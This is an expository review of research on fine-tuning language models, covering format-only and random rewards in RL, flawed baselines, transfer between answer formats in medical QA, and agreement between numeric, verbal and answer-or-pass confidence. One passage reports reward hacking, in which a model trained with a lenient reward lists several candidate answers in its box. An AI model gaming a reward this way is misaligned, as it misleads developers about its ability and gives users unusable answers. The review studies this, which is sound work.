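Wang and colleagues tested whether the starting model had already been solving these problems but writing the answers in the wrong place. At several points in the run that rewarded the correct answer to the wind problem, they had another language model, QwQ-32B, judge whether each response contained the correct answer anywhere.

| Training step | Responses with a box | Accuracy by extractor | Accuracy by language model |
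|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6% | 36.0% | 35.8% |
| 20 | 83.6% | 53.8% | 57.2% |
| 60 | 97.4% | 69.8% | 70.6% |
| 1,860 | 94.2% | 74.0% | 74.6% |

The two measures of accuracy are almost equal at step 0, so the extractor missed few correct answers outside the boxes. By step 60, the model was giving about twice as many correct answers, and almost none of that increase is format gain in Lyu's sense.

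The models probably never wrote many of the missing answers. About 40% of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's MATH-500 responses ended in repetition, which can stop a model from reaching a final answer, compared with about 2% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's. Training a repetitive model with a reward that requires an answer teaches it to finish. The user then gets more correct answers, which is a real improvement, but the model may be no better at solving problems than it was in the responses it finished before training.

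This took very little training. Wang and colleagues also trained the model for 20 steps with no reward, only a term that encourages more varied text. Accuracy rose to 63.4%, close to the format-only result, although they did not establish that it had the same cause. In the run shown in the table, most of the improvement came within 60 steps. Accuracy then rose by another 4.2 points while the share of responses with a box fell slightly, so this later gain is more likely to reflect improved reasoning.

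### Models that already know the format

The large format-only gains in *Spurious Rewards* and the one-example study came from base models in the Qwen2.5 family. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a format-only reward on six models already fine-tuned to follow instructions. This was a control for the paper's own method, which rewards a model for being confident. GPQA in the table is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

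| Model (all instruction-tuned) | MATH-500, before and after | GPQA, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 14.7% → 15.0% | 17.9% → 24.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 49.6% → 53.3% | 20.6% → 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.8% → 55.8% | 24.7% → 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 74.4% → 75.6% | 24.4% → 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.2% → 77.4% | 31.1% → 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.4% → 87.3% | 22.5% → 34.0% |

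The average gain was 1.9 points on MATH-500 and 0.7 on the easier GSM8K. The clearest comparison is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The base model gained 29.0 points from a format-only reward in the one-example study, while the instruction-tuned version gained 1.2 here. The test setups were not identical, but that could hardly explain so large a difference. Earlier fine-tuning had probably taught the instruction-tuned version to finish its responses and box its answers.

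Gains on GPQA were larger, averaging 5.6 points, and the three models that gained the most had the lowest starting scores, all below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that reliably gives a readable letter should rarely score that low, so these three were probably losing points to unreadable answers. A model can therefore follow the format well on one test and poorly on another.

Even the small gains may not all come from format. When Prabhudesai and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct random rewards instead of rewards for format, it scored within half a point of the format-only version on all five of their tests. For every test except GSM8K, they also trained on the test questions, without the answers, so practice on those questions could have helped whatever the reward.

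A small format-only gain also doesn't imply that rewarding correct answers would teach much reasoning. In the one-example study, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved only from 73.4% to 75.6% on MATH-500 after training on 1,209 problems with the true reward, because its developers had already achieved most of the gain that this kind of training offers.

### Were the starting models measured fairly?

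Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued in a May 2025 essay that several well-known RL papers had tested their starting models badly. They compared the starting scores in seven papers with scores for the same models from official releases or other researchers' standardised evaluations. They found that the starting score was much too low in most of the papers. A better prompt, recommended sampling settings or a few worked examples could produce much of the reported gain without training.

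The 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Spurious Rewards* is one of these scores. Other groups have measured the untrained model at about 64% on MATH-500. With that baseline, the true reward's final score of 78.5% is a gain of about 14 points instead of 29, and random rewards gain about 7 instead of 21. The format-only model, at 63.2%, gains nothing. The one-example study reports 51.0% for the same untrained model and 79.2% after training on the wind problem. That gain is 28 points from the reported baseline but about 15 from 64%.

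These subtractions mix scores from different test setups. A reader of the essay objected that a better setup might raise the trained model's score by the same amount, leaving the gain unchanged. Published scores can't settle this without someone running both models in the better setup. Chandak and colleagues asked researchers to release their trained models and individual responses so that others could do so. They also accepted that it isn't entirely fair to compare a trained model given no worked examples with a starting model given some, but argued that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples, which require no training.

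Shao and colleagues provide some evidence on the objection. They trained and tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several prompts. Before training, its accuracy was 49.4% with the default prompt, 55.8% with a prompt that only introduced each question as a "Math Problem", and 63.2% with the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt. After the same training, the three versions performed similarly. If all three finished near 78.5%, the gain from the true reward would be about 29, 23 or 15 points, depending only on the prompt.

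Readability alone does not explain these differences, because the "Math Problem" prompt raised accuracy even though it reduced the share of readable responses from 78.9% to 72.1%. A paragraph of Latin placeholder text produced the highest starting accuracy, 68.8%. That is 19.4 points above the default prompt with no training, a larger gain than the format-only reward had produced after 300 steps. Other irrelevant text did not always help. Accuracy with a single prompt is therefore a poor measure of what this model could do before training.

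Part of the problem may lie in the template, the fixed text that surrounds every question, such as a general instruction and markers for the start and end of the user's turn. A base model has not been fine-tuned to use a particular template. According to Wang and colleagues, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), by Liu, Chen and others, found that changing the template greatly affects the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5-Math models, and that base models can do much better with no template. If a template lowers the starting score, RL can produce a gain just by getting the model used to the template.

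A worked example in the prompt can also raise an untrained model's score. Wang and colleagues put the wind problem and a solution written by the model before each test question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH-500, 3.8 points below the version trained on that problem. The choice of example mattered, since four official examples raised the score only to 59.2%. The 1.5B model scored 59.0% with the wind example and 72.8% after RL training on the same problem, so training added 13.8 points more than the example did.

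## Does training on multiple-choice questions improve answers in other forms?

A model that learns to pick B on the planet question may have learned something about planets, how to reason through such questions, or only how to choose among four options. To separate these possibilities, researchers ask for the same answer in another form, such as free text.

### One medical model and three response types

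Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025), in *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that already follows instructions, to answer medical exam questions in three forms: a letter, a short answer or a ranked list of possible answers. They were mainly interested in lists because a doctor who sees a single wrong diagnosis may adopt it.

All the training questions came from the same multiple-choice collection. For the short-answer and list formats, a language model rewrote the questions to make sense without their options and dropped any it classified as impossible to convert.

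For SFT, a larger model wrote responses in the required form, and the researchers kept only those with the correct answer. For RL fine-tuning, the reward depended on the form:

- A letter earned a point if it matched the key.
- A short answer earned a point if the correct phrase appeared anywhere in it.
- For lists, the researchers tried three rewards in separate runs. One gave a point if the correct answer was anywhere on the list. Another gave 1/r points if it was in position r, so third place earned a third of a point. The last also gave 1/r, but a language model decided whether an item meant the same as the correct answer.

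The researchers then tested every copy in all three forms on four medical benchmarks. A language model graded the short answers and lists, because a disease or drug can have several names. A list counted as correct if the right answer was anywhere on it. In the table, the first row gives the starting model's average accuracy and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

| Training | Tested on multiple choice | Tested on short answers | Tested on lists |
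|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting accuracy) | 13.4% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| SFT on multiple choice | **+26.2** | +4.9 | +17.7 |
| SFT on short answers | +24.2 | **+3.4** | +11.2 |
| SFT on lists | −2.8 | −42.0 | **+9.0** |
| RL on multiple choice | **+25.9** | +3.1 | +0.1 |
| RL on short answers | +23.4 | **−18.0** | −36.4 |
| RL on lists, any position | +9.0 | −24.2 | **+16.7** |
| RL on lists, 1/r | +4.8 | −21.3 | **+21.6** |
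| RL on lists, 1/r with a model as judge | +7.1 | −12.8 | **+20.9** |

RL on multiple-choice questions raised accuracy by 25.9 points on multiple choice, 3.1 on short answers and almost nothing on lists. These results suggest that the gain is mostly limited to the trained format, but we can't be sure without an explanation for the starting accuracy of 13.4%.

### Why the multiple-choice gain is so large

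The starting model answered 43.2% of the questions correctly without any options, so it should have done much better than 13.4% with them. Some questions could not be converted, so the two sets aren't identical, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points. One possible cause is that the model had trouble answering with letters. According to *Fine-Tune on the Format*, by Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin, many small or partly trained models struggle to give the right letter even when they can select the text of the right option.

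Prompting the starting model to reason step by step before answering raised its multiple-choice accuracy to 31.2%, recovering much of the lost accuracy without any training. Measured from that baseline, RL on multiple choice added 8.1 points to multiple-choice accuracy instead of 25.9. The gain on short answers hardly changes because the new prompt barely affected the starting model's short answers, so the gap between the two gains shrinks from about 23 points to 5.

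Training on short answers, whether by SFT or RL, also raised multiple-choice accuracy by more than 23 points, without any practice at choosing letters. Most of the multiple-choice gain therefore probably came from something that training on either format teaches, such as ending a response with a readable answer. Better medical reasoning is a less likely explanation, since it should have improved short answers by a similar amount.

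The gain on short answers is small but fairly steady. SFT on multiple choice added 4.9 points with the ordinary prompt and 4.2 with the step-by-step prompt. With a stricter scorer that accepts only the wording in the answer key, SFT added 3.2 points and RL added 2.1, from a starting score of 7.9%.

The gain on lists is much less reliable. SFT on multiple choice raised list accuracy by 17.7 points with the ordinary prompt but lowered it by 12.7 points with the step-by-step prompt. List length may explain the reversal, because a longer list has more chances to include the right answer. With the ordinary prompt, the trained model's lists averaged 142 items and the starting model's averaged 2.4. With the step-by-step prompt, the trained model's averaged 1.5 and the starting model's averaged 186. Extra items may stop helping once they start to repeat, as they did here.

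Mean reciprocal rank limits the benefit of listing many answers. Each question scores 1/r, where r is the right answer's position in the list, or zero if the list omits it, and these scores are averaged. A right answer in 50th place therefore scores only 0.02. SFT on multiple choice raised the mean reciprocal rank with the ordinary prompt from 33.1% to 39.7%.

### Large losses without lost knowledge

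Supervised fine-tuning on lists cut the model's short-answer accuracy from 43.2% to 1.2%, while its list accuracy rose to 48.9%. The model kept writing lists when the prompt asked for a single answer, and the scorer could not extract an answer from them. The 42-point drop therefore mostly reflects a failure to switch formats rather than a loss of medical knowledge, though that failure is still serious for a user who needs one answer.

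RL on short answers lowered accuracy even in that format, from 43.2% to 25.2%. The reward required only that the correct phrase appear somewhere in the answer, and the model learned to put several answers in the box. On the planet question, "Mars, Jupiter, Venus" would have earned full reward. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers did not intend. The model that marked the test answers had instructions to penalise such responses. The trained copy also often put several answers into one item when writing lists, and scored only 3.6% in that format.

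RL on lists reduced short-answer accuracy under all three rewards, but the size of the loss depended heavily on how the reward was computed. In smaller follow-up experiments, Taveekitworachai and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini, the model that judged list items during training, with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Short-answer accuracy after training was 43.2% with the new judge, up from 30.4% with the old one. This matches the starting model's accuracy, so training on lists does not have to make short answers worse. Multiple-choice accuracy also rose, from 20.5% to 33.1%, and list accuracy stayed about the same.

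Runs with nearly the same setup also gave different results on short answers. AlphaMed, a model from another group, started from the same Qwen model and was trained with RL on the same multiple-choice questions. It scored 40.5% on multiple choice, close to the new run's 39.3%, but 9.5% on short answers, compared with 46.3% for the new run and 43.2% for the starting model. AlphaMed trained for about twice as many steps, and its reward did not depend on layout. Neither difference seems to explain the gap, because doubling the training or removing the layout reward had little effect in the researchers' own runs.

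Much of AlphaMed's loss was recoverable. The step-by-step prompt raised its short-answer accuracy from 9.5% to 24.5%, and further RL on short answers raised it to 38.4%. The 9.5% alone could therefore mislead an evaluator into thinking that RL on multiple choice had destroyed the model's ability to answer freely.

The effect also depends on the starting model. RL on lists lowered short-answer accuracy in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model but raised it from 35.7% to 40.2% in the 3-billion-parameter version. It also raised short-answer accuracy from 31.0% to about 40% in OpenThinker3-7B, which other developers had already trained to reason. So RL on lists does not always cause the large drops shown in the table.

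### Whether SFT or RL carries over better

The first version of the medical paper, from September 2025, concluded that RL was more robust than SFT across answer formats. The January 2026 revision, retitled *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models*, reversed this conclusion. Its abstract reports that SFT is more stable across formats, while RL is often more brittle, depending strongly on the reward design.

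Some of the September results support each conclusion. The SFT copy scored higher than the RL copy in all three test formats after training on multiple choice or short answers, but the RL copies scored higher in all three after training on lists, whichever reward they had. The first version emphasised SFT's failure on lists. Someone who gives more weight to RL's lower scores after training on short answers would reach the opposite conclusion.

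The SFT copies learned from responses by Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a larger and newer model, while the RL copies learned from their own attempts. A difference between them could therefore come from medical knowledge or reasoning that the SFT copies picked up from the larger model, as well as from the training method.

### Measuring consistency across four forms

Average accuracy in each format may not show whether a model answers the same questions correctly in all of them. Liu and colleagues, who found that training GLM4-9B on multiple-choice questions barely improved its answers in other formats, built a set of questions to test this. They took multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks and kept those that at least three of four language models labeled as having a single answer, making sense without the options and being automatically gradable. This left 11,842 questions.

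Language models then wrote each question in four forms, with three wordings of each. The planet question could become:

- multiple choice, with the original four options
- true or false: "Jupiter has the shortest day of any planet"
- fill in the blank: "The planet with the shortest day is ___"
- open: "Which planet has the shortest day?"

People who checked a sample of the rewrites judged that they preserved the answer 91.7% of the time, so some of the inconsistency between forms will come from faulty rewrites rather than the model.

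A model solves a question in one form if it answers at least two of the three wordings correctly. Liu and colleagues then compute three figures:

- pass@4 = share of questions solved in at least one of the four forms
- pass^4 = share of questions solved in all four forms
- cross-format robustness = pass^4 ÷ pass@4

Suppose two models take a test of four questions, each asked in four forms. Model A solves only question 1, but in all four forms. Model B solves only question 1 as multiple choice, question 2 as true/false, question 3 as fill-in-the-blank and question 4 as an open question. Both have 25% accuracy in every form. Model A has a pass@4 of 25%, a pass^4 of 25% and a robustness of 100%. Model B has a pass@4 of 100%, but its pass^4 and robustness are zero.

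Guessing raises pass@4 more than pass^4. A model that always guesses on true/false questions will get about half of them right, and each correct guess counts towards pass@4. It counts towards pass^4 only if the model also solves the other three forms of the question. A high pass@4 is therefore weak evidence of knowledge, and pass^4 is the more demanding measure.

### Training on several forms

Liu and colleagues used SFT to compare training on multiple choice alone with training on a mixture of question forms. They kept all versions of a question together in either the training set or the test set, so no model had seen a test question in another form. Each question supplies three training examples if it appears only as multiple choice and twelve if it appears in all four forms. Expanding 30% of the questions into all four forms therefore makes the training set 1.9 times as large (0.7 × 1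 + 0.3 × 4), and expanding all of them makes it four times as large.

To separate variety from quantity, the researchers repeated multiple-choice examples until that training set was also 1.9 times its original size. These are the results for GLM4-9B, in percent:

| Training | pass@4 | pass^4 | Multiple choice | True/false | Fill in the blank | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 12.1 | 47.7 | 62.6 | 24.8 | 26.6 |
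| Multiple choice only, 1.9× | 81.6 | 12.1 | 53.2 | 63.5 | 22.6 | 26.6 |
| 30% expanded at random, 1.9× | 90.4 | 17.0 | 51.6 | 73.9 | 28.0 | 30.7 |
| 30% expanded by inconsistency, 1.9× | 90.2 | 17.8 | 51.1 | 73.9 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| All expanded, 4× | 92.2 | 19.6 | 52.7 | 77.5 | 32.5 | 34.2 |

Multiple-choice training left pass^4 at 12.1%, while training on the same number of examples in a random mixture of forms raised it to 17.0%. The model trained on the mixture scored 1.6 points lower on multiple choice than the multiple-choice-only model, but 10.4 points higher on true/false, 5.4 on fill-in-the-blank and 4.1 on open questions. The benefit therefore came from the variety of forms and not just from more training.

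Cross-format robustness fell slightly after multiple-choice training, from 15.8% to 14.8%. This measure divides the share of all questions the model solved in every form by the share it solved in at least one form. The first share stayed the same and the second grew, so the drop does not mean that the model became less consistent on questions it could already answer.

Higher fill-in-the-blank accuracy accounts for about half of the rise in pass^4 from 12.1% to 19.6% with full expansion. Pass^4 counts only questions the model solves in all four forms, so it can't exceed accuracy in the weakest form, which here is fill-in-the-blank. Before training, the model got about 49% of its correct fill-in-the-blank questions right in all three other forms too. If that proportion had stayed fixed, the rise in fill-in-the-blank accuracy alone would have lifted pass^4 to about 15.9%. The rest of the gain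 came from the proportion rising to 60%.

Full expansion is resource-intensive, so the researchers also looked for the questions that would benefit most from it. They measured the starting model's accuracy on each training question in each form and took the standard deviation across the four forms. This is zero when accuracy is the same in every form, and 0.5 when the model is always right in two forms and always wrong in the other two. Expanding the 30% of questions with the largest standard deviations recovered 75% of full expansion's gain in pass^4, compared with 65% for a random 30%. Expanding a random 10% still recovered more than half of the gain.

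These results are evidence for training on every form that users will need. They are weaker evidence that training on varied forms helps with forms absent from training, because the mixed training sets contained all four tested forms. Testing this would require leaving one form out of training and evaluating the model on it.

*Beyond Multiple Choice* offers some evidence that open questions could replace multiple choice in training. It rewrote 20,000 multiple-choice questions as open questions and used them for RL on Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models that can read images. The resulting models matched models trained on multiple choice on multiple-choice tests, and scored about six points higher on open questions. The method sorts questions by the type of answer they need and checks each type differently. This careful checking may be why the training improved open answers, while the medical reward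 that accepted any answer containing the right phrase made them worse.

Other developers have trained on a mix of answer forms from the start. *Med-U1* (2025) used RL on medical tasks ranging from multiple choice to calculation and longer written answers, with a penalty for excessive length. The model improved on several benchmarks and on tasks unlike those in its training. Measuring how much the mix contributed to such a gain requires comparing the model with one given the same amount of training on a single form.

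### Larger models and unfamiliar questions

Liu and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and on GLM4-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. The table gives pass^4 in percent.

| Model | No training | Multiple choice only | 30% at random | 30% by inconsistency | All expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 12.1 | 12.1 | 17.0 | 17.8 | 19.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 11.9 | 13.4 |
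| GLM4-32B | 26.0 | not reported | not reported | 28.0 | 31.1 |

The main result held for Llama-3.1-8B, where multiple-choice training again left pass^4 almost unchanged. This time, training on a random 30% of the questions worked better than choosing inconsistent questions. Random selection is also simpler because it doesn't require testing the starting model on every training question first.

Before fine-tuning, GLM4-32B solved 26.0% of questions in all four forms, more than the 9-billion-parameter model did after training on all four forms of every question. The same training added 5.1 points to GLM4-32B's score. Expanding only 30% of the questions recovered 39% of that gain, compared with 75% in the smaller model, so partial expansion may work less well in larger models. There was no version of GLM4-32B trained only on multiple-choice questions, so it is also unclear whether single-format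 training would carry over better in a larger model.

The gains were much smaller on questions from other sources. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, full expansion raised GLM4-9B's accuracy by 0.9 points on multiple choice, 1.2 on open questions and 0.1 on true/false. Training on multiple choice alone changed accuracy by +1.7, −1.1 and +0.5 points, respectively. As in the earlier results, multiple-choice training helped least on open questions, but differences this small could be due to chance. Training on several forms clearly made the model more consistent on the kinds of questions it was trained on, but whether it improved reasoning more generally is much less certain.

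### Changing the question instead of the answer

A gain can also fail to carry over when the form of the answer stays the same and only the question looks different. *SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives a list of conditions on several true-or-false variables, and the model has to find values that meet every condition. It always answers with a string of zeros and ones, such as 101, and a program accepts any string that works.

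The researchers can present the same condition in several ways:

- In mathematical notation, it might be x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃, which means that x₁ is true, x₂ is false or x₃ is true.
- In DIMACS, a compact notation for computer programs, the same condition is `1 -2 3 0`. The minus sign means "false" and the zero ends the line.
- In a story, Alice is happy if she gets at least one of three cookies, and each kind of cookie stands for the value of a variable.

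Zhao and colleagues used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on puzzles in mathematical notation with three to eight variables. The model improved on new puzzles in the same notation, including ones with more than eight variables. But it improved very little on equivalent puzzles written in DIMACS format or as stories. On the DIMACS puzzles, it tended to write long but faulty reasoning without first translating the conditions into a clearer form.

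Learning did carry over between tasks that used the same notation. Another copy of the model was trained on a harder task, in which no solution meets every condition and the model has to meet as many as possible. It also improved on the original puzzles. For this model, changing the notation hindered transfer more than switching from the harder task to the easier one.

The result is harder to interpret because the starting model was weak. It could barely solve the puzzles even in mathematical notation, and direct RL on the story version was also less effective. The model may have improved at the logic but still failed because it couldn't turn the stories into the right logical conditions.

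## Do numbers, words and decisions express the same confidence before any training?

Training a model to give more accurate percentages should also improve its decisions about when to pass, but only if both depend on the same confidence. None of the studies in this section trained the models they tested, so they show how closely the formats agree before training.

### Three requests about the same questions

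Ghosh and colleagues tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 3,000 questions each, half factual and half mathematical. The models expressed confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels, and a decision to answer or pass. The researchers calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two formats put the questions in the same order of confidence, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order reverses the other. They had set 0.60 in advance as the minimum for treating two formats as measures of the same confidence.

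| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | +0.13 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.07 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | +0.25 |

The scoring rule (+1 if right, −2 if wrong, 0 for a pass) allows a more direct check, because answering scores better than passing on average only when confidence is above two thirds. At 90% confidence, answering scores 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.7 points on average, so a model whose decisions matched its ratings should never pass. The models gave ratings of 90 or higher 13,121 times, yet they passed on 26.8% of those questions.

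In many of these cases, the number was probably wrong and passing was sensible. On the 842 questions that Ghosh and colleagues used to compare confidence measures, the models were right only 28% of the time. At that accuracy, always answering would lose an average of 1.16 points per question.

The correlations pool all five models and all the question sets, which can distort them. If one model gives higher confidence numbers than another and also passes on more questions, the pooled correlation falls even if the numbers and passes agree within each model. One of the five, a base model, also used almost no labels except "certain" and "no idea".

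### How crowding weakens a correlation

About 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher, which leaves little variation to compare with other measures of confidence. For example, suppose a model's internal estimates for ten questions are 50%, 55% and so on up to 95%. When asked for a number, it writes 90 for the question with the lowest estimate and 95 for the other nine. When asked for a label, it chooses "certain" for the question with the highest estimate and "fairly confident" for the other nine.

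Neither format ever reverses the order of the estimates, but the number separates only the lowest question from the rest, and the label separates only the highest. Each has a rank correlation of 0.52 with the estimates, yet their correlation with each other is 0.11. A single underlying confidence could therefore produce a correlation as low as the +0.13 that Ghosh and colleagues found between numbers and labels.

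Crowding can't explain the negative correlation between numbers and passes (95% confidence interval: −0.11 to −0.03), because two formats that preserve the order of the same estimates can have a correlation close to zero but not below it. The negative correlation could come from pooling different models, or the passes may depend on something other than the estimate behind the numbers.

Larger models also tend to reuse a few confidence numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including the commercial models GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to give their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its responses, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible numbers. Gemini gave a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. The models' confidence scores still separated right answers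 from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs from 0.74 to 0.88.

A different rating scale can recover some of the lost information. Dai and Wang measured how well each model's ratings distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, relative to how well it did the task. A score of 1 means that the ratings lose nothing. GPT-5.2 scored 0.92 with a 0–100 scale and 0.95 with a 0–20 scale, while Llama-4-Maverick, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.82 to 0.89. Every model scored higher with the 0–20 scale than with the 0–100 scale, but a 0–5 scale was too coarse.

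When the lowest allowed rating was 60, the models' confidence ratings still clustered near 100 instead of spreading over the allowed range. The models also tended to give round numbers on unusual scales such as 0–73. Their ratings therefore partly reflect which numbers they tend to write, and training could change that tendency without changing how well they judge their answers.

*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven small models on 524 trivia questions and found more severe crowding. On average, the models gave 91.7% of their readable ratings as 95 or higher, and two models never went below 50. But when Cacioli averaged the ratings across models, they still followed the difficulty of the questions, with a rank correlation of 0.50, so the ratings contained some information about difficulty even though a single model's rating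 rarely showed it.

Cacioli also tried a set of ten labels, from "no chance" to "almost certain". In five of the seven models, accuracy on the trivia questions fell below 5%, compared with 59% to 76% with the numeric prompt. This may be because the label prompt included an instruction to classify confidence in "the answer above" but no instruction to answer the question first. The result is weak evidence about whether labels suit these models, because the prompt had disrupted the answers they were supposed to rate.

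### Turning words into numbers

To calculate the ECE of a phrase such as "fairly sure", an evaluator first has to assign it a number. People disagree about which number to assign, according to the research reviewed in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026). The paper also cites evidence that language models translate such phrases into numbers much as people do, but that the models' prior beliefs about a statement distort the numbers they give.

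*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models on multiple-choice questions. Each model rated its confidence in every option, once with a percentage and once with a phrase. The seven phrases had equally spaced values, from 0 for "very low" to 1 for "very high". With Llama-3.1-8B, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.51 for percentages and 0.44 for phrases. With the 70-billion-parameter version, percentages had the lower error, at 0.41 compared with 0.45 for phrases.

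If the researchers had set "very high" to 0.9, the same responses would have produced a different ECE. Rank correlations would not change as long as the phrases stayed in the same order, so the choice of values can't explain the weak correlations in the Qwen2.5 models.

Average confidence was also higher when the prompt presented an answer as the model's own instead of the user's, by 18 points with percentages and 27 points with phrases. A comparison of two formats can therefore change with a detail unrelated to the question.

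### Stated confidence and token probability

Evaluators can also measure a model's confidence without asking for it, by reading the probability the model assigns to each token, or piece of text, in its answer. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared this measure with stated confidence in 30 open models. On eight tasks with fixed answer options, the average correlation between the two across questions was 0.135. The correlation tended to be weaker when the stated ratings were bunched together, but more varied ratings were not necessarily well calibrated.

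The token probability of an answer depends on the text before it, so it isn't a fully stable measure of confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions (20 combinations). It kept each answer, its stated confidence and whether it was marked correct fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when calculating token probability. That text was either little more than the question or the original prompt, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct.

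| Confidence measure | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.70 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.57 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.76 |

Stated confidence looks better than token probability in one comparison and worse in the other, although the answers and stated confidences are identical. Which measure did better clearly changed in 8 of the 20 combinations by AUC, and in 8 by ECE. The average token probability rose from 0.15 with one prompt to 0.73 with the other, so a threshold chosen for one would not work for the other. Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction. When the prompt asked only for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, the results were much closer to those from the original prompt.

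Kim and Kang also gave the models answers to rate. Stated confidence was only 5.6 points higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong answer to the same question. Switching between two accepted forms of a correct answer changed stated confidence by 11.4 points, about twice as much.

Confidence ratings can have a good AUC even if they don't depend on the answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which every answer to a question got the same confidence, based only on how hard the question was. The AUC was 0.83 and the ECE was 0.01. Confidence expressed in two formats could therefore agree because both depend on the question's difficulty, even if neither depends on the particular answer.

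### Agreement within and between conversations

Probabilities should also be consistent with one another, whatever the truth turns out to be. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested this with forecasts of future events, using three rules:

- The probabilities that an event will and will not happen must add up to 100%.
- A more demanding version of an event can't be more likely than a less demanding one.
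- Two descriptions of the same event must have the same probability.

In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% chance that it would not, which add up to 123%. Someone who paid 35 cents and 88 cents for bets that each return a dollar if they win would spend $1.23 and get back exactly $1. Gemini also gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because if Russia controls at least 75%, it also controls at least 70%.

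When three models answered related questions in separate conversations, their answers broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions were in one conversation, violations fell to 10% of the 30 scenarios for Gemini and to one scenario for Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google.

The first figure probably overstates the inconsistency, because any deviation counted as a violation, even 50% and 51% for two descriptions of the same event. The researchers also sampled the responses with some randomness and didn't report how much a forecast varied when they repeated the same question. But such small variations are unlikely to account for a total of 123%.

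A model's answers may agree within a conversation without reflecting a stable belief. If the model can see that it earlier answered 35%, it can subtract that from 100% to get the matching 65%. Similarly, when an evaluator asks for a percentage and then a label in one conversation, the model may translate its first response instead of judging the answer again. Asking in separate conversations is a stricter test of whether two formats share an underlying confidence.

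### One underlying confidence or several?

The weak correlations could mean that a model has no shared internal estimate of confidence and handles each kind of request separately. They could also mean that it has one estimate, but its answers reflect it poorly because each format limits them to a few values or adds errors.

Research on larger models suggests that confidence ratings and decisions share a source. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Later, the models saw their answers again and decided whether to give them to a user or say "I don't know". The ratings predicted these decisions better than they predicted whether the answers were correct, by an average of 0.16 in AUC. This held whether the ratings were numbers or labels.

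When a model's confidence numbers are crowded together, they can hide a connection between its confidence and its decisions. In one of Kumaran's results, Gemma-4-31B gave a confidence of 100 more than 98% of the time on MMLU-Pro, and its numbers did not predict its decisions, but its labels for the same questions did. An evaluator who had asked only for numbers might have concluded that the model's confidence and decisions were unrelated.

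Kumaran also used a simple classifier to predict whether Gemma-4-31B would pass, based on its internal activity just after it answered and before it had seen the option to pass. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.94. Changing that activity in a direction associated with stated confidence changed how often the model passed. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had found a similar causal effect in Gemma-3-27B. They concluded that stated confidence and token probability each capture only part of a richer internal signal.

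This signal may not be an estimate of correctness. The classifier for correctness reached an AUC of only about 0.66. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, Kumaran also removed the part of the labels that token probability could predict. The remainder still helped predict passing (median AUC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance. Kumaran therefore interprets stated confidence as a sign of how ready the model is to stand by its answer.

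These models are much larger than the Qwen2.5 models, and they did not have to apply a scoring rule. The evidence therefore better supports a shared source for models of about 27 billion parameters or more, but it doesn't favor either reading for the smaller ones.

The readings make different predictions about fine-tuning:

- **Separate habits:** training on percentages should improve only the percentages, so labels and passes would each need their own training.
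- **One estimate, and training improves it:** every format should improve, though a heavily crowded format may show little of the gain.
- **One estimate, and training improves only the report:** percentages should spread out and become more accurate, while passes stay the same. A better scale or prompt might achieve part of this gain without training.
- **A shared readiness to answer:** training percentages to match correctness could separate them from the signal behind the model's decisions. The percentages would improve, but the model might still answer questions on which it should pass.

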